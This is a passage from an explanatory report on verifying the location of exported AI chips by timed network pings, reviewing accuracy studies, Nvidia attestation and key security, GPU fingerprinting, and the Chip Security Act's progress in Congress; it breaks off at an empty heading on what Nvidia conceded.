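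The third step depends entirely on the owner, and an owner who forgets to change the firewall looks the same as one whose chips have been moved. Under the plan, enforcement would rely on regulatory penalties at first. Chips could later slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once someone has thoroughly validated the system. If a suspicious result persists, the operator would trace the messages' route, compare it with records of internet addresses, and ask the internet provider about its network. That work could clear many honest owners, but it needs skilled staff.

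The plan includes satellite positioning as a possible supplement for data centers close to a restricted border. Galileo, the European Union's satellite network, can sign its navigation messages, which makes them much harder to fake than ordinary GPS signals. Owners would have to install antennas. The signature would prove that a message came from Galileo, but not that the antenna was in the same building as the chip.

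### The processor between the chip and the network

Most AI chips can't run the exchange by themselves. A server's general-purpose processor, the CPU, runs the operating system and network software, and the AI chip does the calculations the CPU sends it. The CPU, which the chip's owner controls, would therefore receive the landmark's challenge, pass it to the AI chip to sign, and send the signature back.

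This can still work if the secret key never leaves the AI chip and the chip signs a new random number for every timed ping. The CPU can then delay or lose a message, but it can't produce a valid one. If the CPU is far from the chip, the round trip only gets longer. The plan requires that the CPU merely relay signed messages and that it have no way to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. (Whether an owner could extract the key from the chip itself, as Tee and Happel fear, is a separate problem.)

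The plan does not specify what the chip signs during the 20 pings. If the chip signed only once, when the connection opened, and the CPU then answered the pings alone, the landmarks would be measuring the distance to the CPU. Newer products that package the chip and CPU together reduce this risk, because the two can't be far apart.

Signing every reply adds delay. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), the source of the plan's European figures, suggests a faster method. The two machines agree on a shared secret beforehand, and the reply is a short code computed from the secret and the random number. If computing the code takes about the same time on every machine, the operator can allow for it when converting delay to distance. An AI chip would have to keep the secret from the CPU, though, since a CPU that knew it could reply without the chip.

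### What the studies located

The plan aims for a precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometers. It cites three studies as evidence that this is achievable, though none of them located an AI chip. Two are by Kohls and Diaz and by Cho and colleagues. The dated third, *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), is the source of both the plan's calibration and its method of combining distances. Two of the three studies used RIPE Atlas, a public network of machines for measuring the internet. Cho and colleagues tested servers belonging to VPN companies, which route customers' traffic through other places.

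| Study | Targets | Landmarks | Result | Dishonest behavior tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz | 943 European servers in the Nym anonymity network | 40 or 80 other Nym servers for each target | Median error of 60 km | False locations and manipulated timings, in simulation only |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 RIPE Atlas machines in the United States | 22 or 37 cloud servers, or 450 RIPE Atlas machines | With 450 landmarks, a bound under 100 km for about 45% of targets | 206 machines outside the US mainland with false US locations; 8 more distant machines, with and without VPNs |
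| Cho and colleagues | 559 commercial VPN servers worldwide | Up to 780 RIPE Atlas machines | 280 landmarks gave the same verdicts as all 780 | VPN companies' own claims about where their servers are |

All three studies used ordinary pings for these results. Sheng and colleagues had written a program that signs its replies, but it couldn't run on the RIPE Atlas machines. The published precision therefore doesn't include the time an AI chip would need to sign. At the fiber speed, a signing time of 5 ms would add 500 km to the bound on the chip's distance unless the operator subtracted it.

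### Sixty kilometers in Europe

VerLoc is for networks whose members don't trust one another. Each server times signals to a random selection of others, and an algorithm searches for the server location that best fits the measurements. Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, had installed a prototype on thousands of servers, so Kohls and Diaz could test it outside the laboratory.

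Their median error was 60 km, so half of the estimates were off by at least that much. The mean was 178 km, and since the errors in the better half were no more than 60 km, those in the worse half must have averaged at least 296 km. An error of that size could make a chip in Warsaw appear to be in Kaliningrad. The plan's summary correctly describes a "median error under 100km," but its section on accuracy gives this as accuracy "within a 100km radius," without mentioning the median.

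Some of the large errors may come from inaccurate location records rather than the method. Server operators had entered their nearest town, and Kohls and Diaz used the center of that town as the true location. When they compared 1,395 of these entries with a commercial location database, the countries differed for 126. A chip registry with verified addresses would avoid much of this confusion.

The plan's figure of 80 landmarks comes from Kohls and Diaz. Each server in their study had exchanged pings with about 900 others, and they drew a new random 80 from these for every target instead of using one fixed set for the whole continent. Still, a fixed random set of 80 should do about as well on average, and using 40 changed the median error by less than half a kilometer. The number is plausible for Europe, where internet connections are dense, but the study provides little evidence about Southeast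 Asia.

The evidence on dishonest servers comes from simulations of 1,000 servers in 15 European countries. When 50 of them (5 percent) falsely reported being in another country, VerLoc rejected all 50. It accepted the 950 honest servers but placed only 815 of them in the right country. False claims first got through when dishonest servers made up 30 percent of the network. An operator of trusted landmarks would face a situation closer to the 5 percent case, because a smuggler controls the chip but not the landmarks.

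That result is encouraging, but the simulated liars had ordinary internet connections. VerLoc caught them because too many of their replies were too slow for their claimed locations. The simulation did not include private lines, which Brass and Aarne had identified as a research gap. O'Gara and colleagues, who consider using VerLoc's algorithm to locate AI chips, list both converting delay to distance and combining distances as technical problems.

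### Four hundred and fifty landmarks in the United States

Sheng and colleagues did their research at Witness Chain, a company that builds blockchain services. They calculated the farthest a machine could be from its claimed location, given all the landmarks' measurements. With 450 landmarks, this bound was above 100 km for more than half of the honest machines. The bound is a stricter standard than the error of a best guess, so their results are not directly comparable with VerLoc's, though the plan describes them as "similar precision."

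The table shows their results for different numbers of landmarks. The last column uses the price IAPS gave Transformer, $25,000 per server per year.

| Landmarks | Honest targets with a bound under 100 km | Honest targets with a bound under 1,000 km | Servers at $25,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% | $550,000 |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% | $925,000 |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% | $11.25 million |

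The 37 cloud servers most closely match the rented network in the plan. The 450 landmarks were RIPE Atlas machines, and a chip regulator might have to pay for its own. Going from 37 to 450 would cost about $10 million more a year and reduce failures at the 1,000 km limit from 15 to 5 percent. Failure rates may be lower for AI chips, which are in data centers with fast links, whereas many RIPE Atlas machines are cheap devices on volunteers' connections.

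Sheng and colleagues tested false claims by assigning false locations in the United States to 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico. All of them had bounds above 1,000 km, so a limit of 1,000 km rejected every false claim. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut the failure rate for true claims to 2 percent, but about a tenth of the false claims passed.

A limit of 1,000 km could be enough in Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan. A chip that met the limit could be in several Southeast Asian countries but not in China. But Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, and a chip 200 km from its claimed location would usually pass because its bound would be nearly the same as that of a chip at the claimed location. The plan therefore recommends especially dense landmarks around Taiwan, but none of the studies measured how well they would work there.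 A single nearby landmark, as in the IAPS exclusion test, may be more useful in such a place than hundreds of distant ones.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* later gave a more precise figure, saying that ping checks can locate a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). In Europe, more than half of VerLoc's estimates were that accurate, but many were far worse. In the United States, at most about 45 percent of targets had a bound that small, even with 450 landmarks. Fifty miles is a reasonable figure for a typical result in a well-connected region, but an operator could not guarantee it for every chip.

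The plan also says that VPNs cannot defeat the system. Sheng and colleagues tested this with five machines in Europe and three in South America that used VPN servers in the United States. The smallest bound was about 5,000 km without the VPN, and the worst exceeded 9,000 km with it because the detour slowed the replies. The result fits the physics, but eight machines on other continents are a small and easy test that provides no evidence about a chip moved only a few hundred kilometers.

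### A curve that covers 95 percent of observations

In the second step, the landmarks ping one another to establish how far apart two machines can be for a given delay. Sheng and colleagues plot each pair's distance against its round-trip time, then draw a curve along the upper edge of the points to show the greatest distance observed at each delay. In their data, machines with a 30 ms delay between them were anywhere from about 400 to 1,500 km apart.

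The plan says that the curve used by Sheng and colleagues lies above only about 95 percent of the points. In their basic method, the curve lies above all the points it uses. The closest match to the plan's description is their variant for networks with untrustworthy landmarks, which discards a chosen share of the points, starting with those that have the most distance per millisecond. Because this also discards some honest measurements, they raise the curve by a correction factor, 1.2 in their example. The plan doesn't mention this factor.

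A curve fitted to real measurements gives much tighter bounds than the speed of light in fiber. When Sheng and colleagues used 450 landmarks, 95 percent of honest machines met the 1,000 km limit with the fitted curve, but only 67 percent did with the fiber speed.

The price of the tighter curve is that some bounds are wrong. If 95 percent of observations fall below it, about one measurement in 20 comes from a machine farther away than the curve allows. Suppose that ten landmarks each measure the same honest chip and that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten bounds are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore:

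1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

If the operator simply takes the area where all ten circles overlap, one wrong bound produces a circle that excludes the chip's real position, so the overlap is in the wrong place or doesn't exist. The plan therefore needs a method that tolerates some faulty measurements, even if nobody is cheating.

Sheng and colleagues' method ignores a fixed number of the smallest bounds in every direction. If it ignores two out of ten, the chip's position can fall outside the region only when at least three bounds are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1.2 percent. Ignoring bounds also enlarges the region, which makes the chip harder to clear.

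The plan recommends the same method as protection against hacked landmarks, but the two ignored bounds can't cover both hacking and accidental errors. If two of the ten landmarks are hacked and give false bounds, the method has no allowance left for accidental errors, and there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other eight is wrong. In the US test, Sheng and colleagues reported a classification error of 5 percent when all the landmarks were honest and 12 percent when 2 percent of them (nine of 450) were dishonest.

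Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. Landmarks often share cables, so a chip with an unusually direct connection could be outside several bounds at once. Fewer than 40 percent of chips would then have any wrong bounds, but ignoring two bounds would help those chips less, because they could have more than two wrong.

A bigger problem is that an owner who wants to cheat can choose the connection. Sheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far a dishonest machine can be from its claimed location, but the proof assumes that honest landmarks never underestimate a distance. A private line faster than the connections the landmarks measured would break that assumption, as it would for any calibrated speed. The curve is a good way to decide which chips to look at first, but the physical limit is better evidence that a chip is outside China.

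Network researchers still use the physical limit to check claimed locations. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) converts ping times to distances using the speed of light in fiber and compares them with the advertised locations of public diagnostic servers.

### Where fewer landmarks are enough

Cho and colleagues wanted to speed up location checks for researchers who use commercial VPN servers to study the internet. VPN companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate how many countries they cover, so they had probably misstated the locations of some of these servers. That makes the servers a more realistic test than simulated false claims, although a company that misstates its server's country isn't necessarily trying to fool a ping test.

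The check rejects the company's claim about which country it is in if a reply reaches a landmark too quickly to have come from there, and accepts the claim otherwise. The speed limit was 153 km per millisecond, the fastest that Cho and colleagues had measured between any two landmarks. This is another statistical limit, well below the speed of light in fiber.

This method accepts a server's claimed location unless the reply times rule it out, so a server that replies slowly to every landmark passes. An anti-smuggling check has to reject unproven claims. Under the IAPS design, a slow chip fails because it hasn't shown that it is outside China. A set of landmarks that works well for this method may therefore not be adequate for an anti-smuggling check.

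The best selection method needed 280 of the 780 landmarks, or 36 percent, to reproduce all the full pool's verdicts. (The abstract gives 32 percent.) The plan cites this as a sign that operators could use fewer landmarks while "maintaining accuracy," but Cho and colleagues measured agreement with the full pool, not whether the verdicts were true. The 280 figure also comes from one selected set, and they warn that another selection might leave out an important landmark.

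Every disagreement was over a claim that was rejected using the full pool of landmarks but accepted using the smaller one. Fourteen landmarks chosen at random gave the same result as the full pool 90 percent of the time, so on average about 56 false-looking claims out of 559 would have been accepted. That might be acceptable for a first screening, but a smuggler needs only one such claim to be accepted.

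These studies also cast doubt on the claim in AI Frontiers that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Sheng and colleagues used 450 for the United States alone. The 280 landmarks covered the world, but only to test whether a machine was in a given country. More than half of the original pool was in Europe, and only 122 landmarks were in Asia.

The location of landmarks seems to matter more than their number. According to *Where's Waldo Library?* (2026), earlier research found that landmarks within 40 km of a target were the most accurate. Avellar recommends putting landmarks in or near major data-center hubs. AI chips are concentrated there, so a chip regulator has an easier task than researchers who need to locate machines anywhere. But a data center outside the main hubs would need its own landmark or a looser test.

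### Checking again the next day

The seventh step should reduce false alarms from temporary congestion, but how much it helps depends on how quickly network conditions change. Cho and colleagues found that conditions change slowly. When they compared the shortest round-trip times between RIPE Atlas landmarks in each hour of one day, the times from any two hours had a correlation of at least 0.995. A chip that fails the check at noon because its traffic takes a long detour will probably fail again at midnight. Repeating the check over several days gives the routes more time to change.

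VerLoc's field test shows how common slow connections can be. In repeated trials, Kohls and Diaz's confidence test rejected 5,775 of 32,768 results, or nearly 18 percent, although they didn't expect anyone to be manipulating the measurements. In about three-fifths of these cases, more than 80 percent of the timings were unexpectedly slow. Kohls and Diaz thought that a server that failed consistently should look more suspicious than one that failed occasionally, but they left longer-term tests for later work. Because a persistently bad route could also cause consistent failures, the plan's inquiries to internet providers are important.

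Even rare false failures become a problem if the chip acts on the result automatically. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a location check over mobile networks, whose delays depend heavily on how the network schedules its traffic. In simulation, a low-delay service reduced the variation to 2.6 ms, equivalent to about 260 km of fiber, and the system rejected every reply that had gone through a 300 km relay. But even with a time limit that 99.9 percent of honest replies met, 10,000 chips checked once a day would produce about ten false failures daily. If chips erased their keys after one slow reply, each of these failures would disable an honest owner's chip. *5G CATS* therefore suspends a chip that fails until it passes again and leaves its key intact.

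Of the newer measurements, those in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) come closest to the plan's intended use. The paper timed connections to a rented cloud server with a GPU. The timings were consistent with the server's true location and ruled out nine of 11 other data-center locations around the world. Of the 169 measurement points that responded, one appeared to reply faster than light would allow, probably because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that reading as inconsistent with the others, so it tolerated a faulty measurement point, though no attacker was involved. But the test covered only one server at one site, and the pings timed the server's network connection, not a reply signed by the GPU.

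## The H100 demonstration and the security of keys stored in chips

In the network studies behind the unsigned plan, ordinary servers answered the pings. An AI chip would have to answer almost as quickly and also prove which chip it is. The public evidence that it can consists of a 2025 demonstration on Nvidia's H100 and publications by Nvidia and outside researchers about the keys in Nvidia's chips.

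### A prototype built in a few weeks

*The Chip Security Act* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) gives the fullest description of the demonstration. The foundation, a think tank that supports the bill, reports that a small team located an H100 by ping using only off-the-shelf software. It calls the team data center security experts, but the team attributed the prototype to "generalist software engineers" who had worked on it for a few weeks.

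The chip's attestation proved its identity, and timed messages to landmark servers gave its distance from them. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, according to Transformer. This service runs a customer's program in a region the customer chooses, so the team didn't have to buy or install any servers. A permanent network might need different hosting, since the unsigned plan advises against data centers on private backbones like Google's.

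Neither the foundation nor Transformer names the builders or reports where the H100 was, what distances the pings gave or how long the chip took to sign. The foundation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) for ping checks in general rather than for this demonstration.

The two accounts also don't establish that the H100 signed every timed reply. The simplest setup with off-the-shelf software is for the chip to attest once and the server's CPU to answer the pings, which would locate only the CPU.

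The demonstration is good evidence that a first version needs no unusual engineering, but weaker evidence about how much work is left for Nvidia, because the team wrote no firmware. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary," and their list of what a chipmaker would still have to add matches the one in the IAPS design. The CAIS Action Fund is less careful and cites "working prototypes" on H100s to answer people who doubt that the technology is feasible.

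The people running the demonstration also wanted it to work. Unlike a smuggler, a cooperative owner opens the firewall, leaves the chip where it is and doesn't interfere with the key. A more informative trial would have one team run the check while another secretly moved the chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a similar trial, in which Lucid would build the system and a government-funded institute would attack it under a test plan that Lucid could not review beforehand. One target is to detect an unauthorized change in the location of GPUs. The two sides would publish the results even if the check failed.

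### How much signing time a landmark can subtract

The distance formula needs a correction for the time the chip spends signing, since each millisecond adds 100 km at the fiber speed:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − subtracted signing time) ÷ 2

A slow signature does not reduce precision if it always takes the same time, because the landmark can subtract that time. If an H100 took between 30 and 35 ms to sign, however, the landmark could safely subtract only 30 ms, and some bounds would be up to 500 km too large. If it subtracted the average, 32.5 ms, a chip that signed in 30 ms would get a bound up to 250 km too small, and the landmark could clear a chip that was in China. The safe amount to subtract is therefore the shortest time in which anyone could make the chip sign, including an owner who has tuned it to run faster than normal.

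In the IAPS example from Japan, the Tokyo chip passed with less than 0.3 ms to spare. The example used ordinary ping times, which don't include signing, so a signature that took half a millisecond would have made the chip fail unless that time was subtracted. The margin is much larger when a landmark in Singapore checks a chip in Kuala Lumpur. The limit is 19.7 ms and a straight fiber round trip takes 3 ms, which leaves almost 17 ms for the signature, detours and queues.

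The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* guesses that signing would either take less than 1 ms or add a constant delay that the landmark could subtract. This is plausible for a short message and a purpose-built function, but Nvidia's existing attestation check is much slower. On an H100 or H200, the first run normally takes 45 to 60 seconds, according to a cloud provider's *Confidential compute attestation guide*. If a landmark timed the whole check, its upper bound on the chip's distance would be at least 4.5 million km, which is too large to rule out any location on Earth.

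Most of that time has nothing to do with signing. A developer on Nvidia's forum outlined the process in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

1. The software that wants to check the chip generates a random number.
2. It asks the GPU's driver, which runs on the server's CPU, for an attestation report. The driver gets signed measurements of the firmware from a small processor on the GPU.
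3. The software requests the GPU's certificate and checks that it is valid.
4. It checks the report's signature against the certificate.
5. It compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia has published for genuine firmware.

Only the second step has to be timed. The landmark could stop the clock when the signed report arrived and do the rest later. The first-run time also includes downloading Nvidia's reference values. The 45-second result shows why the existing check can't simply be used as a ping, but it doesn't show that a timed signature is impractical. Someone still has to measure the second step on real H100s, many times and under load, and find both the fastest and the average times.

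### What Nvidia's attestation is for

Attestation is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a machine without trusting the company that runs it. The customer uses attestation to check the GPU before sending it any data. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that confidential computing protects data while the chip is working on it, even from someone with full administrative control of the server. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H100 and H200.

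*5G CATS* notes that Nvidia's service attests the firmware's state and whether confidential mode is on, but not where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes one way to address this for rented machines. The cloud provider issues certificates for its hardware, which a customer can use to confirm that an attested machine is running on that provider's equipment. The certificates also help prevent a machine in one place from passing off another machine's attestation as its own. But the customer has to trust the provider's certificates, and the provider is the suspect in the larger of the two smuggling routes that Grunewald and Fist modeled.

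According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), Nvidia tries to stop software attacks, attempts to restore old software, and "basic physical attacks," such as reading the data that passes between the GPU and the rest of the server. The paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. CNAS had already cited this exclusion for the H100, and the 2025 edition keeps it while also covering Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

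Excluding laboratory attacks is reasonable for Nvidia's customers, because a cloud company that used one to read a tenant's data would risk its whole business. A smuggler has much more reason to try such an attack if he can keep a $50,000 chip only by deceiving others about its location.

Nvidia also excludes denial of service, meaning attempts to stop the machine from working or responding. A customer whose rented GPU stops responding can switch to another company, but a regulator doesn't have that option, and attestation doesn't help it tell whether a smuggler has blocked the replies or an owner has a broken network card.

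Confidential computing works only with certain Intel and AMD processors, so the demonstration's approach wouldn't automatically work in every server that contains an H100. A purpose-built firmware function might avoid this restriction. Outsiders also have difficulty assessing how well the protection works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of Nvidia's system, had to reconstruct much of the system because it is proprietary and very complex. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

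A skilled adversary with physical possession of a chip might extract its stored key and let another device answer in the chip's place. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that this would be difficult, because Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself and it is very small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious about the H100's key, saying it is "unclear how well-secured this is." Nobody has publicly shown that a smuggler has taken a key from an H100. But Nvidia doesn't promise that the key would withstand a serious attempt to extract it, and a location check would give people a new reason to make one.

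Discarded chips are another risk. Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that secrets from a decommissioned chip could in theory give another processor a false identity (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). A chip registry could reduce this risk by canceling a chip's key when its owner scraps it, but the owner would have to report the disposal honestly, and someone would have to check that a chip reported as scrapped isn't still responding to pings.

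CNAS proposed hardening future chips, which would help, but chips already in use need a different kind of protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a separate security processor, which would disable the chip if anyone broke in. By its estimate, development would take one to two years, and mass-producing the enclosures and fitting them to existing chips would take another year.

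### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel want to identify the chip without a stored secret. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences in how fast a chip's parts run, so two chips of the same model are never quite identical. In *DrawnApart* (2022), Laor, Mehanna and colleagues used such differences to tell apart GPUs of the same model through a web browser, as a way of tracking people online. Tee and Happel apply the idea to data-center chips.

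In the test, a GPU's many small processing units, which work in parallel, race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a unit reads shows when it got there. Over many rounds, the order of arrival forms a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A starting number, called a seed, determines which part of each unit races and how long it waits first, so a new seed produces a new pattern. This prevents an owner from recording one answer and replaying it after moving the chip.

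Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the resulting patterns. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the returned pattern with the stored one. Each seed would be used for only one check.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched single runs with 98.8 percent accuracy. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent). In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different patterns.

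These results are promising for a first attempt, but the test involved only 24 chips. With thousands of chips, some patterns would be more alike, and Tee and Happel expect that each check would then need more runs. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether the program can detect an unregistered chip, because the program always picks the closest match among the registered ones. To reject a substitute, the regulator would need to limit how much two patterns from one chip can differ. Patterns from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips.

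Timing is a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which adds 290,000 km to the distance bound unless the landmark subtracts it. If the landmark subtracts it, the run time has to be extremely predictable. An owner who could make the test run 1 percent faster would gain 29 ms, or 2,900 km at the fiber speed, which is enough to hide the whole distance between Hainan and Singapore (less than 2,000 km). Tee and Happel recognize this risk, but they tested only identification. Their method can help identify the chip that replied, but it is currently far too slow to locate it.

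One way around this is to keep the GPU's fingerprint separate from the ping times. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* does this and records both in one certificate. The pings can then be fast, but their timing doesn't prove that the fingerprinted chip answered them. That may be acceptable for a cloud customer confirming what a provider has rented out. But a smuggler could have one machine answer the pings while the real chip supplied its fingerprint from another country a few seconds later.

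Fingerprints would also be hard to introduce for chips already in use. Recording enough patterns for monthly checks over five years would take about 23 minutes per chip, assuming eight runs for each of 60 seeds. That's manageable in a factory, but an H100 sold in 2023 has no such record, and its owner would have to let someone make one. Tee and Happel also have to show that the patterns stay stable after shipping, restarts and temperature changes, and that nobody can predict them without the chip. They suggest developing several tests, so that an adversary who had beaten one might still face another, but the manufacturer would have to run those before the sale too.

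### Whether large numbers protect the key

Supporters of ping checks accept that someone might fake a chip's location, but reply that large-scale smugglers would have to do this for every chip. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this makes the check a strong deterrent for big data center projects, which would involve many thousands of chips.

As an argument about cost, the reply works better against small smugglers than against the large ones it mentions. Suppose, for illustration, that equipment and expertise cost $5 million and that each chip then takes $2,000 of work. A dealer with 100 chips would pay $52,000 per chip, more than the $50,000 price of each H100 routed through Malaysia. For all 2,400 of those H100s, the cost would fall to about $4,100 per chip, and for 100,000 chips it would fall to $2,050. The same pattern holds whenever the initial cost is large.

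The argument is stronger for detection. If the deception had a one in 1,000 chance of failing for each chip in each round of checks, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure among 2,400 chips would be about 91 percent. A smuggler with ten chips would have a 99 percent chance of getting through the same round.

A failed check matters only if someone notices it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data center with 2,400 chips would replace about 11 a year, so two or three wrong answers in the first month would look like ordinary faults. Monthly checks would produce about 29 wrong answers in a year, which should attract attention unless the network itself causes many false failures.

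A visit could settle the matter sooner, but inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. Inspectors would have exposed the replicas by testing whether a sample of the chips could sign a challenge during the visit. They could also detect a small device that signs with a stolen key by giving it a large calculation, because it couldn't do an H100's work.

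*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly requires guards, access controls and inspections instead of relying only on signing keys or physical fingerprints. That is a demanding standard for an ordinary data center in Malaysia, and it gives up much of the staff savings that made ping checks attractive. A regulator could reserve it for the largest sites, where a stolen key would be worth the most.

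## How engineers, chipmakers and Congress received the feasibility claims

Nobody had published a test of a ping check against a determined smuggler when Congress took up the idea in May 2025. In its diffusion rule, BIS had only asked certain chip buyers how they would verify location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed several computer chips in his earlier career as a particle physicist, wanted to make verification compulsory by a set date.

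### Foster's plan and the Chip Security Act

According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster planned to give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules. One would require tracking to ensure exported chips stayed where their licenses allowed. The other would stop unlicensed chips from booting, a harsher version of RAND's offline licensing. Foster thought the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Preventing a chip from booting would be more complex.

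Congress took up the easier part, location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, according to AI Frontiers. Foster and seven other House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on May 15, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Act would give Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips, and exporters would have to report any diversion they learned of.

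The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, would wait for a feasibility study. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that rules out requiring kill switches, which let someone else disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which restricts or disables a chip outside an approved area.

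The bill has since become looser. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated July 15, would have had Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms," a broader term than location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

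The committee's text gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days. It also counts periodic on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, as Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Pings are another, and Commerce decides which to require. It may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The argument over feasibility could therefore have a direct legal effect, because Commerce could settle for audits if it decided that pings were not ready on that day.

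The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to BIS at $12 million through 2031. That would pay ten employees an average of $240,000 a year to write the regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate includes no landmark servers but is still 12 times the figure IAPS gave for a whole location system. The budget office did not estimate what chipmakers would spend on firmware, because the law on unfunded mandates does not treat a condition on an export license as a mandate.

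The Act's best chance of passing is now as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The manager's amendment to the Senate version would include it, according to an article that Senator Jim Banks's office posted on July 15, 2026 (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the measure to the defense bill. As of December 4, Congress had neither passed the bill nor released its final text. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might be able to comply without its chips responding to a ping.

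Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster still intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate.

### What engineers and researchers said

Reuters wrote that independent technical experts agreed with Foster about the technology, but did not name them or say how many it had interviewed. It is unclear whether they meant a check that works for honest owners or one that also works against smugglers. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centers. Google does this on a large scale, but it runs the buildings and the network, so it doesn't face an owner who wants to deceive it.

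Several of the engineers quoted by name in Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, were discussing other methods. Scott Best, who works on chip security at Rambus, came closest to endorsing a ping check. In his version, the chip measures its distance from several known servers when it starts up. The servers have to authenticate themselves because an owner could set up impostors in a private data center. Best thinks a chip could then determine, "to a limited degree," that it was in North America and not northeast Asia.

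The IAPS design avoids the impostor problem because the landmark measures the round-trip time. Best also has a commercial interest, since Rambus sells security processors that could run such a check.

Mike Borza, a security scientist at Synopsys, was much more skeptical. He predicted huge costs and said that people who wanted to keep using their chips could easily defeat the technology. But he was mainly talking about radio-based location and geofencing, and one concern was battery life, which doesn't matter for an H100.

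Erik Wood of Infineon calculated in 2020 that embedding location tracking in a secure facility would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would be trivial on a $50,000 AI chip, but securing an H100 is a different job with a different cost.

Mark Tehranipoor, an engineering professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described systems that ping their neighbors. If someone moves one away, the others detect its absence. This reveals less to outsiders than reporting a location, but it would not detect a smuggler who moves all the systems together. For example, the 2,400 H100s that left Malaysia might well have kept responding to one another's pings in China.

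None of these four engineers assessed the IAPS design itself. The professors interviewed for the unsigned plan probably know more about timing over the internet, but the plan doesn't record their individual opinions.

*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by the American Security Fund and GeoComply, supports timed checks. GeoComply sells location services and could gain business from a mandate. The two organizations argue that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its real location. This fairly describes the Malaysian case and is a good reason to want a location check, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

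Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, policy researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), produced the most detailed recent assessment. They compared five kinds of location check, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), and judged that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to use. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Such a consistent result suggests that pings have a large cost advantage, but it depends on the range of assumptions simulated. Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations.

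### What Nvidia has conceded

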